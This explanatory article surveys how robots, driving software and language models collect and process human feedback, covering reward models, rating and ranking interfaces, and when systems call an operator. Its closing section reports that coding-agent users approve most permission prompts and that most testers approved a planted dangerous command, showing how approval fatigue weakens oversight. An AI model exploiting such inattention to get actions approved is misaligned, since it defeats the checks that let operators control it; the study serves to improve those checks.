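# Human feedback handling in autonomous systems: filters, buffers and interface design for operator input

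## What counts as human feedback, and what happens to it inside the software?

In machine learning, human feedback is input from a person that changes how a system behaves later. Robots, driving software, game-playing programs and language models learn from it, usually because nobody can write a formula for the desired behaviour. People rate the system's behaviour, compare examples of it, correct it or take control. Software then matches the feedback to the behaviour it concerns, converts it to a form that training code can use, discards some of it and stores the rest.

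Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, taught a Franka robot arm in this way to pick up a broom and sweep a toy into a dustpan. The arm chose from a handful of ready-made moves, such as picking at a point or pushing in a direction. Before it moved, a screen showed the operator (the person who supervises, rates or corrects the system) a camera image with a red dot where the gripper would go. If the dot was too far from the broom handle, for example, the operator pressed the key for "bad". The software then saved the state of the scene, the chosen move, its coordinates and a rating of −1 as one record, and the arm stayed where it was because it carried out only moves rated +1.

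The arm does not learn from the rating immediately. The record first goes into a buffer, a store from which the training code draws examples, often the same ones repeatedly. On the physical robot, training ran only once every 25 steps, with 30 updates each time. The updates adjusted a policy, which is the rule for picking a move in a given situation, and a second network that Hiranaka and colleagues call the critic. The critic is a kind of reward model that learns from the stored ratings to predict how a person would judge a move. Each update shifted the critic's predictions towards the ratings in the buffer, and the policy towards moves with a high predicted rating. The operator's "bad" therefore affects the policy only through the critic, which can also predict a bad rating for moves that nobody has rated, such as a grasp slightly further off. The learner is the whole system whose behaviour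 changes in this way.

Early in training, nearly every proposed move was poor, so the buffer filled with −1s. Once the buffer also held good ratings, the training code drew equal numbers of good and bad ones into each batch before updating. This balancing is a filter in the broad sense of any step that drops, relabels, rescales or reweights feedback before training. In a test of picking up a skillet only, the arm succeeded nine times on average within 250 moves, while a rival method that learned from programmed rewards succeeded once. The evidence on the human side is thin because one operator trained the arm on each task, twice.

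### The kinds of feedback

The key press was a rating, a judgement of one behaviour. Ratings can be binary or scalar. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes an earlier system, GUIDE, in which an observer gives continuous scores while the agent acts. The software uses the scores immediately for training and also stores them so that a reward model can supply scores after the observer leaves. A rating evaluates what the agent did but doesn't specify what it should have done instead.

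A preference pair is two behaviours with a label that marks one as better or both as equal. The label records only their relative order, so both behaviours may be terrible. In a demonstration, the operator performs the task, which gives the learner the right actions directly. However, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) repeats the common complaint that demonstrations are slow and difficult to give.

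Takeovers are demonstrations that start partway through the learner's own attempt. In *OHP-RL* (2026), the operator overrides a Franka arm in real time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in three dimensions. The learner gets actions to copy, and the timing of the takeover is a hint that the policy was heading for trouble. Other corrections are gentler. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) builds on work that treats a push on the robot as evidence about what the person wants, and adds the option of rearranging the scene instead of pushing the robot.

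Free-text feedback can include a reason. In the experiment in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), participants watched a robot fail and gave corrections such as "grasp the cup from the top", which the system used to update a file of skills and rebuild the policy. One sentence can cover many situations, but only if the software interprets it properly. Implicit feedback is a judgement that software infers from what people do, such as keeping an edit or rephrasing a request. It needs even more interpretation, because the person may not mean to give feedback. A user who rephrases a request may have disliked the answer or may have asked the wrong question.

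One formalism covers most of these kinds of data. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the "reward-rational choice" framework, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person is more likely to choose better options. In a comparison, the set has two options. In a demonstration, the person chooses among all the available actions at each step, and the probability of an action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best one. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the demonstration amounts to a preference for the demonstrated path over every alternative. A correction is a local comparison in which the person prefers the corrected path to the one the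 robot took. The inference depends on the software assuming the same options that the person had. For example, "bad" is weaker evidence when the person's only other option was "good" than when they could have said "slightly off".

### Feedback as a measurement

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and describes feedback more broadly, in terms of a person, an interface and a model. It treats feedback as a measurement taken while each of the three is in a particular state. The person may be tired or new to the task, the interface shows certain behaviours and offers certain buttons, and the model is at some stage of its training. If a fresh operator presses "bad" while watching a clumsy early policy, and presses it again two hours later while watching a much better one, the two presses are different measurements,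 although the software receives −1 both times.

Before the software can use a raw measurement $m$, a translation step, $\phi: m \to (\mathcal{T}, r)$, must turn it into a target $\mathcal{T}$, the behaviour being judged, and a value $r$. Translation is trivial for a button beside a single clip. For a spoken complaint, a sentiment classifier might supply the value (−1, 0 or +1), but it would still be unclear whether the target is the last action, the whole task, or the robot's habits in general. Metz and colleagues also want the software to record context, such as the operator's expertise, so that the reward model can take it into account.

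Their nine dimensions classify any kind of feedback.

| Centred on | Dimension | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Intent | evaluate, instruct, describe, or none |
| Person | Expression form | explicit or implicit |
| Person | Engagement | proactive (unasked) or reactive (in answer to a query) |
| Interface | Target relation | absolute or relative to another behaviour |
| Interface | Content level | an instance, a feature, or the feedback situation itself |
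| Interface | Target actuality | observed or hypothetical behaviour |
| Model | Temporal granularity | step, segment, episode or entire behaviour |
| Model | Choice set size | binary, discrete or infinite |
| Model | Exclusivity | sole training signal or one of several |

Engagement (whether the system requests feedback or people volunteer it) and temporal granularity (how much behaviour each rating covers) cause the most trouble for software. A system that requests every judgement can identify which behaviours it showed the person. When people volunteer feedback, they choose what to judge, and their silence can mean that they approve or that they are absent. Volunteered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers also tend to mark the very good and the very bad, so the software should not treat them like survey responses. Coarse granularity makes it hard to tell which behaviour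 a rating refers to, since a rating of an entire episode may reflect only two seconds of it.

Metz and colleagues add seven measures of quality. Expressiveness and ease concern the person. Definiteness (whether the system has an estimate of the reading's uncertainty) and context independence concern the interface. Precision, unbiasedness and informativeness concern the model. Filter designers need to distinguish precision from unbiasedness. An imprecise rater gives different answers to the same clip on different days, and averaging more answers helps. A biased rater errs in one direction, as people do when they give more praise than criticism, and more answers from that rater only increase the software's confidence in the wrong value.

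The framework also ranks kinds of feedback by expected consistency. Metz and colleagues place comparisons of observed behaviour highest and free demonstrations much lower, because inventing a behaviour leaves more room for variation than judging one. They validated the framework by implementing it in software and interviewing experts. This can show that the categories are workable, but it does not test the ranking.

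### From preference pairs to a reward model

A preference pair has no number in it, and most training algorithms need one. The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback, apply it to short segments of behaviour. The reward model gives every step in a segment a number. Add up the numbers for segment A to get $R(A)$, do the same for B, and the model's probability that a person prefers A is

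$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose segment A has three steps with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and segment B has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.0 and 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, which is about 0.31 if the person preferred A and about 1.31 if the person preferred B. If the person preferred B, the update strongly lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B, because the model gave that answer a probability of only 0.27. A tie counts as half a vote for each segment and pulls the totals together.

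Only the gap between totals matters. Totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73, so pairs can't show whether a behaviour is good in absolute terms. The label also covers the segment as a whole. If A won because of its last step alone, the reward model can learn this only from other pairs in which that step appears and the rest differs. Graded labels fit the same formula. Yuan and colleagues write "somewhat better" as (0.75, 0.25) instead of (1, 0). A gap of about 1.1 fits that label best, whereas with (1, 0) a larger gap always fits better.

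### The path through the software

Uni-RLHF shows most of the stages a judgement passes through. Capture starts with a query sampler, which picks the segments to show the annotator. It can pick at random, favour pairs on which several reward models disagree, or favour behaviour close to the current policy. In the simulated walking tasks, the annotator sees two clips of about four seconds each and chooses left, right or equal.

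*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) divides this stage more finely, into sampling, visual transformation, display, the person's own analysis, and the feedback itself. It compares six interfaces, including one where annotators lasso clusters of similar states and rank them, and all six ultimately produce pairwise comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model on which ChatGPT was built, annotators ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and software converted each ranking into every pair it implied, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. Because those pairs are closely related, the training code kept them in one batch element to reduce overfitting.

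Next the software attaches the judgement to its context. This is easy in Uni-RLHF, where each label belongs to a query that the system issued. But a live robot keeps moving, so the software has to record when the input came and which version of the policy was running. The real-robot training system in *USER* (Zang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) indexes its stored data by policy version, time stamp and episode for this reason.

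The software then converts the feedback to a standard format. Uni-RLHF has five label types: comparisons, comparisons by attribute (such as speed or stride), ratings on a few levels, boxes drawn round important objects in an image, and marks at key moments. A comparison becomes the two segments plus (1, 0) or (0, 1) if the annotator prefers one, or (0.5, 0.5) if the annotator chooses "equal". An early preference interface that Shi lists had separate keys for a tie and for "can't tell", but Uni-RLHF instructs annotators who cannot decide to choose "equal". A confident tie and an undecided answer therefore produce the same record, and the reward model learns from both that the two behaviours are equally good.

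Yuan and colleagues filtered labels during collection. They hired about 100 people without experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, mixed in some items that experts had already labelled, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. They tested this procedure by having crowd workers label segments from a simulated left turn at a junction, first with only a task description, then with five worked examples, then with the filter as well. Accuracy rose each time, to 98% agreement with the experts. However, workers could decide most cases by following written rules (reaching the finish beats not reaching it, a collision loses, then the faster car wins), so agreement on a question like "which answer is more helpful" would be a harder test.

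Feedback that survives filtering goes into shared storage. When the learner trains while people label, Uni-RLHF keeps a feedback buffer for segments awaiting judgement and a replay buffer for the learner's own experience, including the reward for each step. In one run, a simulated two-legged walker first explored for 20,000 steps without human input. Every 10,000 steps after that, the software copied 20 random pairs of segments into the feedback buffer, and annotators labelled them while the walker kept training. After each batch of 50 new labels, the software retrained the reward model and recalculated the rewards in the replay buffer. Without this recalculation, the policy would keep learning from outdated rewards. After 200 queries the walker could do repeated front flips, a skill for which a reward function is hard to write. Yuan and colleagues support this result with videos rather than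 a success rate.

They report firmer figures for training on fixed datasets. Across three driving tasks, policies that learned from crowd labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, against 70% for policies that learned from a carefully designed reward function. The crowd-label policies did much better on the left turn (70% against 53%) but worse on straight-road cruising (62% against 71%).

With a physical robot, the software also has to send the new policy back to the machine. Zang and colleagues let the robot, the human operators and the training code run without waiting for one another, and stored takeovers in a separate buffer from the robot's own attempts. This cut the time to learn a peg-insertion task from more than 8,000 seconds to about 1,500. But when new weights arrived too often, learning slowed or failed because the policy kept changing in the middle of an attempt.

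In the last stage, the software reports back to the person. Metz and colleagues hold that good teaching requires this, and *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and position paper, argues for explanations at four phases: development, learning, evaluation and deployment. The red dot on the camera image in the broom task was a modest example that let the operator judge what the arm was about to do. Hiranaka and colleagues saw much better results in each operator's second training run than in the first, and concluded that people quickly learn to give better feedback. But each task had only one operator, who did two runs, so some of the improvement could also be due to chance.

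## Which input should people be given: a thumb, a scale, a comparison or a ranking?

In the broom task, the operator could only answer "good" or "bad". A slider would have let the operator mark a near miss, and a screen showing four possible grasps would have let them rank the grasps. The operator's opinion would be the same each time, but the interface would change what data the learner received and how long the operator took to give it.

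*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) sorts input controls by how many items a person sees at once and whether the person reports an absolute value, an order, or both. If people report an order, the designer also has to decide whether to allow ties.

| What the person reports | One item | Two items | Several items |
|---|---|---|---|
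| Absolute value | one slider (tested) | two sliders | a slider for each item (tested) |
| Order, no ties | – | forced choice | forced ranking (tested) |
| Order, ties allowed | – | choice with a tie option (tested) | ranking with ties (tested) |
| Order and distances | – | – | ranking on a labelled scale, without ties or with them (the version with ties tested) |

A thumb under a chatbot's answer belongs in the top left cell, as a rating with only two levels.

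Any of these controls can include an "I don't know" button, so that the software doesn't record indecision as a tie. Economists call an unsettled preference an incomplete preference.

### What each control does to the data

Someone who rates a single item has to compare it with a standard in their head. That standard drifts, so a 7 given after ten minutes may not mean the same as a 7 given at the start. But a rating shows whether the item is any good, and software can use ratings to compare items that never appeared together.

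A person comparing two items can judge each against the other. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of pairs to an assumption that people find comparing easier than scoring. But a choice between two items gives only one bit of information at most, or about 1.6 bits if ties count. Four items have 24 possible orders, so ranking them can give up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits.

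An order also leaves out how much better one item is than another. Suppose a change to a model improves nine answers slightly and makes a tenth dangerous. In pairwise comparisons, the new version wins nine times out of ten. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that even with unlimited, noiseless preferences, training can produce a model well short of the best one available. Some noise helps, because perfectly consistent people would give the same label to a small gap and a huge one. If people disagree about close pairs and agree about lopsided ones, the share who choose one answer indicates the size of the gap, and the Bradley-Terry model uses this information.

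A slider between the two items lets people show directly how much they prefer one to the other. In two small online studies, with 18 and 14 participants, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found that software learned people's preferences about robot movements faster from such a slider than from choices between two movements.

### Preferences that form a circle

Comparisons can also contradict one another, even when each person is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also uses three consistent people to show that pooled preferences may fit no single order.

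A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent this circle, because it would need $R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A)$. Its best fit treats the disagreement as a three-way tie, giving all three answers the same reward and predicting 50% for every pair, although one answer in each pair wins two-thirds of the time. Its average loss is then 0.69, while a model that could predict two-thirds for each pair would reach 0.64.

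*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that other reward models have the same limit if they give each answer a single score, even when they learn from longer rankings. A model that takes both answers as input can represent a circle, but some of these models must compare every pair to rank a set of answers, which takes 6 comparisons for 4 answers and 780 for 40. When preferences form a circle, no answer is best, so the policy also needs a different goal. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes methods for finding a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, that policy gives A, B and C equally often.

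Repairing the data takes less work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a reward model with one score per answer, but looks for circles and near ties in its preference data and corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a set checked by people. This makes sense when a circle comes from careless clicking, but when it comes from disagreement between people like Ana, Ben and Chloe, the repair favors some people's preferences over others'. Software can tell these cases apart only if each label is stored with the identity of the person who gave it.

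One person's comparisons can also form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), for example if they change their mind during a session. A single ranking can't contain a circle because it lists the options from top to bottom, but the person may still rank them differently the next time.

### The experiment with six interfaces

Ou and colleagues compared the six interfaces using data from 360 people, who remained from an original 635 after quality checks. Half the participants worked on summaries of news articles and half on the colours of photographs, with 30 people per interface in each task. In every round, participants judged one or more versions, and an optimiser used their answers to choose the next settings. The summariser had four settings, including length, and the photo editor had five, such as brightness and contrast. The first four rounds showed preset samples. After that, participants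 could stop when they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

To rank the versions with distances, participants dragged each one into a box on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent". They could put two versions in the same box or leave boxes empty between them.

People with a single slider needed significantly more rounds than people with a pair or with several sliders. The pairwise interface and the ranking with distances took similar numbers of rounds, around seven for text and nine for images according to the fitted models. But the timing models imply that a pairwise round was much quicker, taking about 40 seconds for summaries against 67 for a ranking with distances, and about 7 seconds against 22 for images.

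In the text task, people who had to give a strict ranking used "I don't know" about six times as often as people whose ranking allowed ties. Many of them probably used it to report a tie. The increase in the image task was not significant. Ou and colleagues recommend separate controls for "tie" and "I don't know". However, the optimisers for pairs and rankings discarded both answers, so the experiment can't show how much a learner would gain from the distinction.

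Ou and colleagues compared results using participants' own ratings where the interface collected them, and elsewhere the optimiser's estimate of how much a participant would like each version. The ranking with distances scored significantly higher than all five alternatives on images, but on text it significantly beat only the single slider. They write that it won in both tasks, but their statistics contradict this, because the pairwise interface scored higher on text.

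The questionnaire results also support the ranking less strongly than the recommendation suggests. Satisfaction with the final result did not differ significantly between the ranking with distances and the pair in either task. In the image task, however, participants felt that they gave clearer feedback with the ranking, which scored about 83 out of 100, compared with 69 for the pair.

Ou and colleagues nevertheless recommend ranking with distances as the general choice, and comparing pairs where speed matters most. Their reasoning is sound. A labelled scale allows items from different rounds to be compared even if no item appears in both, which a plain order cannot do. It also makes the order visible at a glance, unlike a row of separate sliders. But their results support the advice much better for images, where people can take in four versions quickly, than for text. The text task was tuning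 four settings of a small summariser, which is very different from judging two detailed answers from a current chatbot. They wrote the paper in 2022 and released it in October 2026, with a note that its argument now matters for training AI models on human feedback.

### Letting experts fix the output

All six interfaces only let people judge what the machine has already made. Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback for a similar reason. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) let professionals say what to change. Twenty-one designers at a large technology company spent 10.5 minutes with each of four tools, giving feedback on web pages that a language model had written.

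The first tool asked designers to choose the better of two pages, which Wu and colleagues call ranking. The others let designers write comments, draw boxes or points on a screenshot and attach notes, or edit the page in design software. The comments and drawings became preference pairs when a language model rewrote each page according to the designer's notes and the software labelled the new version as better than the old one. For direct edits, the software labelled the designer's version as better than the original.

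To check the pairs, six members of the research team took a sample and chose the better page in each pair without knowing which the designer had favoured. Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used it to train the page-writing model, and had the same six people compare the results blind.

| Feedback | Pages or pairs judged | Researchers agreed with the label | Page-writing model after training |
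|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% | worst of the six models compared |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | no improvement |
| Drawings with notes | 181 | 63.6% | best |
| Direct edits | 64 | 76.1% | better than before training |

Designers spent the same time with each tool, so the comparison accounts for how long each kind of feedback takes to give. Edits gave the most reliable labels but took almost three and a half minutes each. Designers made nearly three times as many drawings, which were slightly less reliable. The 1,063 choices were fast to collect, but researchers agreed with only about half of them, the rate expected by chance.

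The reward model trained on the 181 drawings also improved two other page-writing models. The judges preferred pages from the stronger of these, Qwen3-Coder, to pages from GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger 2025 model. However, the reward model started from a model that could already score web pages, and its training data included automatically labeled pairs as well as the drawings.

The agreement figures partly reflect how hard the pairs were. Before the designers saw any pages, software had removed the 24 lowest-scoring of every 32 versions, so a choice between two of the rest was often close. A page that someone has just corrected should beat its original more easily. The judges also belonged to the team that ran the study, although they did not know which model had made which page. Even so, a good model will usually produce close pairs, and a designer who sees a flaw in both pages can't report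 it by choosing one.

### With seconds to spare, a moving robot or limited use of the hands

Richer answers take longer to give, so a fair comparison has to count the time. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people online as they judged whether words were positive or negative. They then used simulated annotators to estimate how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per answer by the number of answers gives the total time.

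| Task | Seconds per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word out of four takes slightly less time overall. Longer rankings, up to ten words, look better in the estimates, but a ten-word ranking would take about 44 seconds, and the simulated annotators don't get tired. Long lists are also less attractive for robot clips, because people read a word almost instantly but need much longer to watch four clips.

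A person can also judge clips in groups instead of in pairs. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave ten people with experience in reinforcement learning a map of a simulated hopping robot's behaviours. They selected two groups of clips and said which was better. In 21 minutes they produced 86.7% more preference pairs than with ordinary pairwise comparison, and a slightly smaller share of the pairs were wrong (10.8% against 12.8%). But the software creates several pairs from each judgement, for example five from a group of three and a group of five, so the higher count doesn't mean people made more decisions. In simulations with equal numbers of pairs, groups that the software selected led to worse policies than ordinary pairs did. Participants also found the map harder to use and more mentally demanding,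 even after half an hour of training.

While a robot is moving, an operator has nothing to rank, because the robot does only one thing at a time. A key or a slider is more practical, and the software can still train on comparisons. *Pref-GUIDE* converts the scores an observer gives during live action into preference pairs. It pairs scores from nearby moments because the observer's standard has had little time to shift between them.

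No study here tests people giving feedback while they operate a robot. The closest is *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, in which Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) showed ten adults with paralysis videos of a robot preparing for a meal. They asked how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce its actions. When participants compared pairs of settings, they finished about 41 of 153 comparisons within the 30-minute limit. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments by speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Participants still rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire.

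Pairwise comparison did badly here partly because the researchers asked people to compare every possible pair. Software that picked the most informative pairs would have needed fewer comparisons, although Shankar and colleagues argue that the burden would still be too high. The quick questionnaire used absolute ratings, which Ou and colleagues advise against for repeated judgements. It asked about the settings in seven contexts but took only about four minutes, so people's standards had little time to drift.

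A questionnaire can miss how settings combine. Shankar and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. Separate questions about speed and sound would lead the software to choose that robot. In a free comment, the person can say that a fast robot should announce itself, but this only helps if the language model that turns comments into rules interprets the remark correctly.

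## When should a system ask a person, and what should it do with input it did not ask for?

The adults with paralysis ran out of time on comparisons partly because the software asked about every possible pair. A system that asks less often has to decide when to ask. It also has to handle unprompted input, such as a correction that a developer types while a coding agent is in the middle of a task.

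### Which behaviours to ask about

The simplest plan is to ask on a fixed schedule about behaviours picked at random. The simulated walker learned to do front flips this way. A schedule makes the operator's workload predictable, and random picks can expose mistakes that the reward model makes with full confidence. But the software also asks many questions about pairs of behaviours that the reward model already ranks correctly.

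To avoid this, the software can train several reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights, and ask a person about the pairs on which the models disagree. Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer clip A to clip B. For clips C and D, all three give 0.5. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is about 0.11 for the first and zero for the second. It is worth asking about A and B because any clear answer contradicts at least one model. C and D are probably about equally good, so a label would add little information.

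Models trained on the same labels can also share a mistake and agree on the wrong answer. They may disagree most about odd behaviour that the policy no longer produces, where a label hardly helps. A sampler that favours clips close to the current policy reduces this waste. However, Yuan and colleagues note that random selection has been competitive with more sophisticated methods in many environments. An ensemble takes more compute to train, so it should beat random selection on the task before anyone relies on it.

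### What a threshold trades

A moving robot needs help at a particular moment, unlike a stored clip, which can be labeled later. Software for live robots often computes a score several times a second and calls the operator when the score passes a threshold. The score may measure novelty (how unlike the training data the situation is) or risk (how likely the current plan is to fail). Novelty and risk can differ, since a new tablecloth is novel but harmless and a familiar cup can be slippery enough to drop.

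Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 1,000 grasps in a shift, and 40 of them would fail without help. The software gives each grasp a risk score before the robot moves. Each request for help takes the operator 30 seconds. Assume for now the operator fixes every bad grasp the software flags.

| Call when the score exceeds | Calls | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless calls | Operator time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
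| 0.9 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 15 minutes |
| 0.7 | 80 | 32 | 8 | 48 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 | 230 | 38 | 2 | 192 | 115 minutes |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 costs 25 minutes and catches 12 more errors. Lowering it again to 0.5 costs another 75 minutes and catches only 6 more. If a failed grasp takes ten minutes to clear up, the first change saves 120 minutes of cleaning and the second saves 60, so the second isn't worth it. In general, a call pays off when

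$$p \times C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{call}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of an error and the two $C$s are the costs of an error and of a call. Here the break-even probability is 0.5/10, or 5%. Of the 150 grasps that score between 0.5 and 0.7, six fail, which is 4%. If each failure broke an expensive part, the lower threshold would be the better one.

This rule needs a probability, but most scores are not probabilities. A neural network's score of 0.7 may correspond to a failure rate of 24% or 2%, so someone has to measure how scores relate to failure rates on the robot in question.

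### A threshold from expert runs

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) derives its thresholds from recordings of successful runs. Tang and Zhi trained a two-armed robot on 30 expert demonstrations of each task and set aside six more for calibration. The policy uses camera images to propose the robot's next 100 actions. Five times a second, the software searches the stored training runs for moments with similar images and compares the first 40 proposed actions with the recorded ones. One score measures how well the images match, and another measures how far the actions differ. The software bases the image score on the worst-matching camera and the action score on the worst-matching arm, so a good match in the overhead view can't hide a problem in the wrist view.

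For calibration, the software computes both scores on the six held-out runs. It sets the image threshold so that 5% of the experts' scores fall below it, and the action threshold so that 5% fall above. During a real run, a proposal has to pass both tests, and the software hands control to the operator after two failures in a row.

The designer thus chooses a percentage instead of a raw score, which makes the threshold comparable across tasks. The rate of needless calls can still differ from 5%, because each run contains many checks and requiring two failed checks in a row removes some alarms. Only a trial can show how often the operator gets a needless call. The calibration runs also contain no failures, so a designer can use them to estimate roughly how much needless work a threshold will cause, but not how many errors it will miss.

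The thresholds for returning control to the software are stricter and exclude the worst 30% of expert scores on each test. With a single threshold, a score close to it could make control switch back and forth. The software also searches the whole memory at this point, because the operator may have moved the task on to a later stage.

Tang and Zhi tested the switching on a box with a lid. In ten runs they shifted the box by 5 cm so that the robot's grasp failed, and in ten others they left it alone. AutoIntervene called the operator after every shift and raised no false alarms. LazyDAgger, an older method that looks for disagreement between policy and operator, caught 40% of the failures and raised a false alarm in eight of the ten normal runs. RND-DAgger, which measures novelty, caught 80% but raised false alarms in nine normal runs. With one threshold for switching in both directions, it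 also kept returning control to the operator, making about five needless calls for every useful one. The test covers one task and one kind of disturbance, and ten runs without a false alarm can't rule out an underlying rate of one run in four.

The main experiment covered seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. After two rounds of takeovers and retraining, the policies had the following average results over 25 unassisted attempts per task.

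| Training data | Success | Extra time under operator control, per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | – |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Takeovers that the operator timed | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Takeovers that AutoIntervene timed | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

The operator's own timing did slightly better on two of the seven tasks, by one attempt in 25 each time. AutoIntervene's biggest leads were 24 percentage points, in folding a towel and packing it into a bag (60% against 36%) and in packing a towel into a box (84% against 60%). Tang and Zhi think that operators hand control back late, so their recordings include stretches the policy could already handle. They did not test this explanation separately. Their time figures count only the seconds in which the operator moved the robot, and leave out the time someone had to spend waiting at the controls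 for a call, which can be as tiring as working.

### Letting a model answer the call

Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, go further and let a learned model make most of the interventions. They started from HIL-SERL, a training system in which an operator watches the robot practise and takes over whenever it gets stuck. They think most of the operator's work comes from attempts that are safe but make no progress.

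UniIntervene therefore looks for stalled progress. A network predicts the result of the robot's current action and gives it a value $V$ that rises towards 1 as the task nears completion. The software then computes a risk from the last $K$ steps:

$$R_t = (1 - V_t) \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \gamma^i \left[\epsilon - \Delta V_{t-i}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the progress expected at each step, $\Delta V$ is the actual change in value, and $\gamma$ (below 1) gives older steps less weight. Suppose the expected progress is 0.02 per step and the value has stayed at 0.4 for five steps. Ignoring the discount, the shortfall is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and the risk is (1 − 0.4) × 0.1 = 0.06. One bad step adds little to the risk, which matters because a robot often passes through low-value moments while adjusting its grip. Near the end of the task, the factor $1 - V_t$ shrinks the risk.

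When the risk passes a threshold, the software searches a memory of earlier rescues for a similar failure and retrieves a good state that the robot reached afterwards. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. The operator steps in only if recovery fails.

Deng and colleagues report 57% fewer human interventions and an 8.6% higher success rate than HIL-SERL over five tasks. The 57% is the drop in the share of robot steps under human control, from 34.3% to 14.6%, not in the number of takeovers. The 8.6% is a relative increase, from 81% to 88%, or seven more successes in 100 test attempts. Chance could produce a gap of that size, although success rose on all five tasks.

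A follow-up by the same group supports the first result better than the second. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems again on three of the original tasks and two new ones. UniIntervene still needed much less human control than HIL-SERL (18.8% of steps against 54.0%), but both succeeded 83.7% of the time on average.

UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot trains, so they may no longer suit the robot's main policy once it has improved. UniIntervene++ instead learns during training which of three controllers should act next: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a successful demonstration, or a program that combines ready-made movements using the estimated positions of objects. Each use of the last two carries a small penalty. A reliable one could still displace the robot's own policy, so the software regularly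 makes that policy act alone for a stretch and lengthens these stretches when it does well.

Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, and average success rose to 89.7%. But people or automated controllers were still in charge for 56% of steps during training. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it learned.

Lin and colleagues report that people still had to take over, mainly early in training, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. Somebody has to watch for those states, and the 0.77% doesn't include that work. Much of the remaining success also depends on the movement program, without which the policy never succeeded on either of the two tasks that Lin and colleagues used to test each component. Some of the human effort may therefore have shifted from rescuing the robot to preparing the tools that help it.

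### Approval prompts and habit

Coding agents that use approval prompts have a very low threshold for asking the operator. In manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users click without reading. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so people evidently do object when a question is rare and concerns something they have an opinion about.

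An Anthropic experiment gives more direct evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this fall, though testers who saw that many prompts may have differed from the others. The testers may also have been less careful than developers working on their own code because they had less to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

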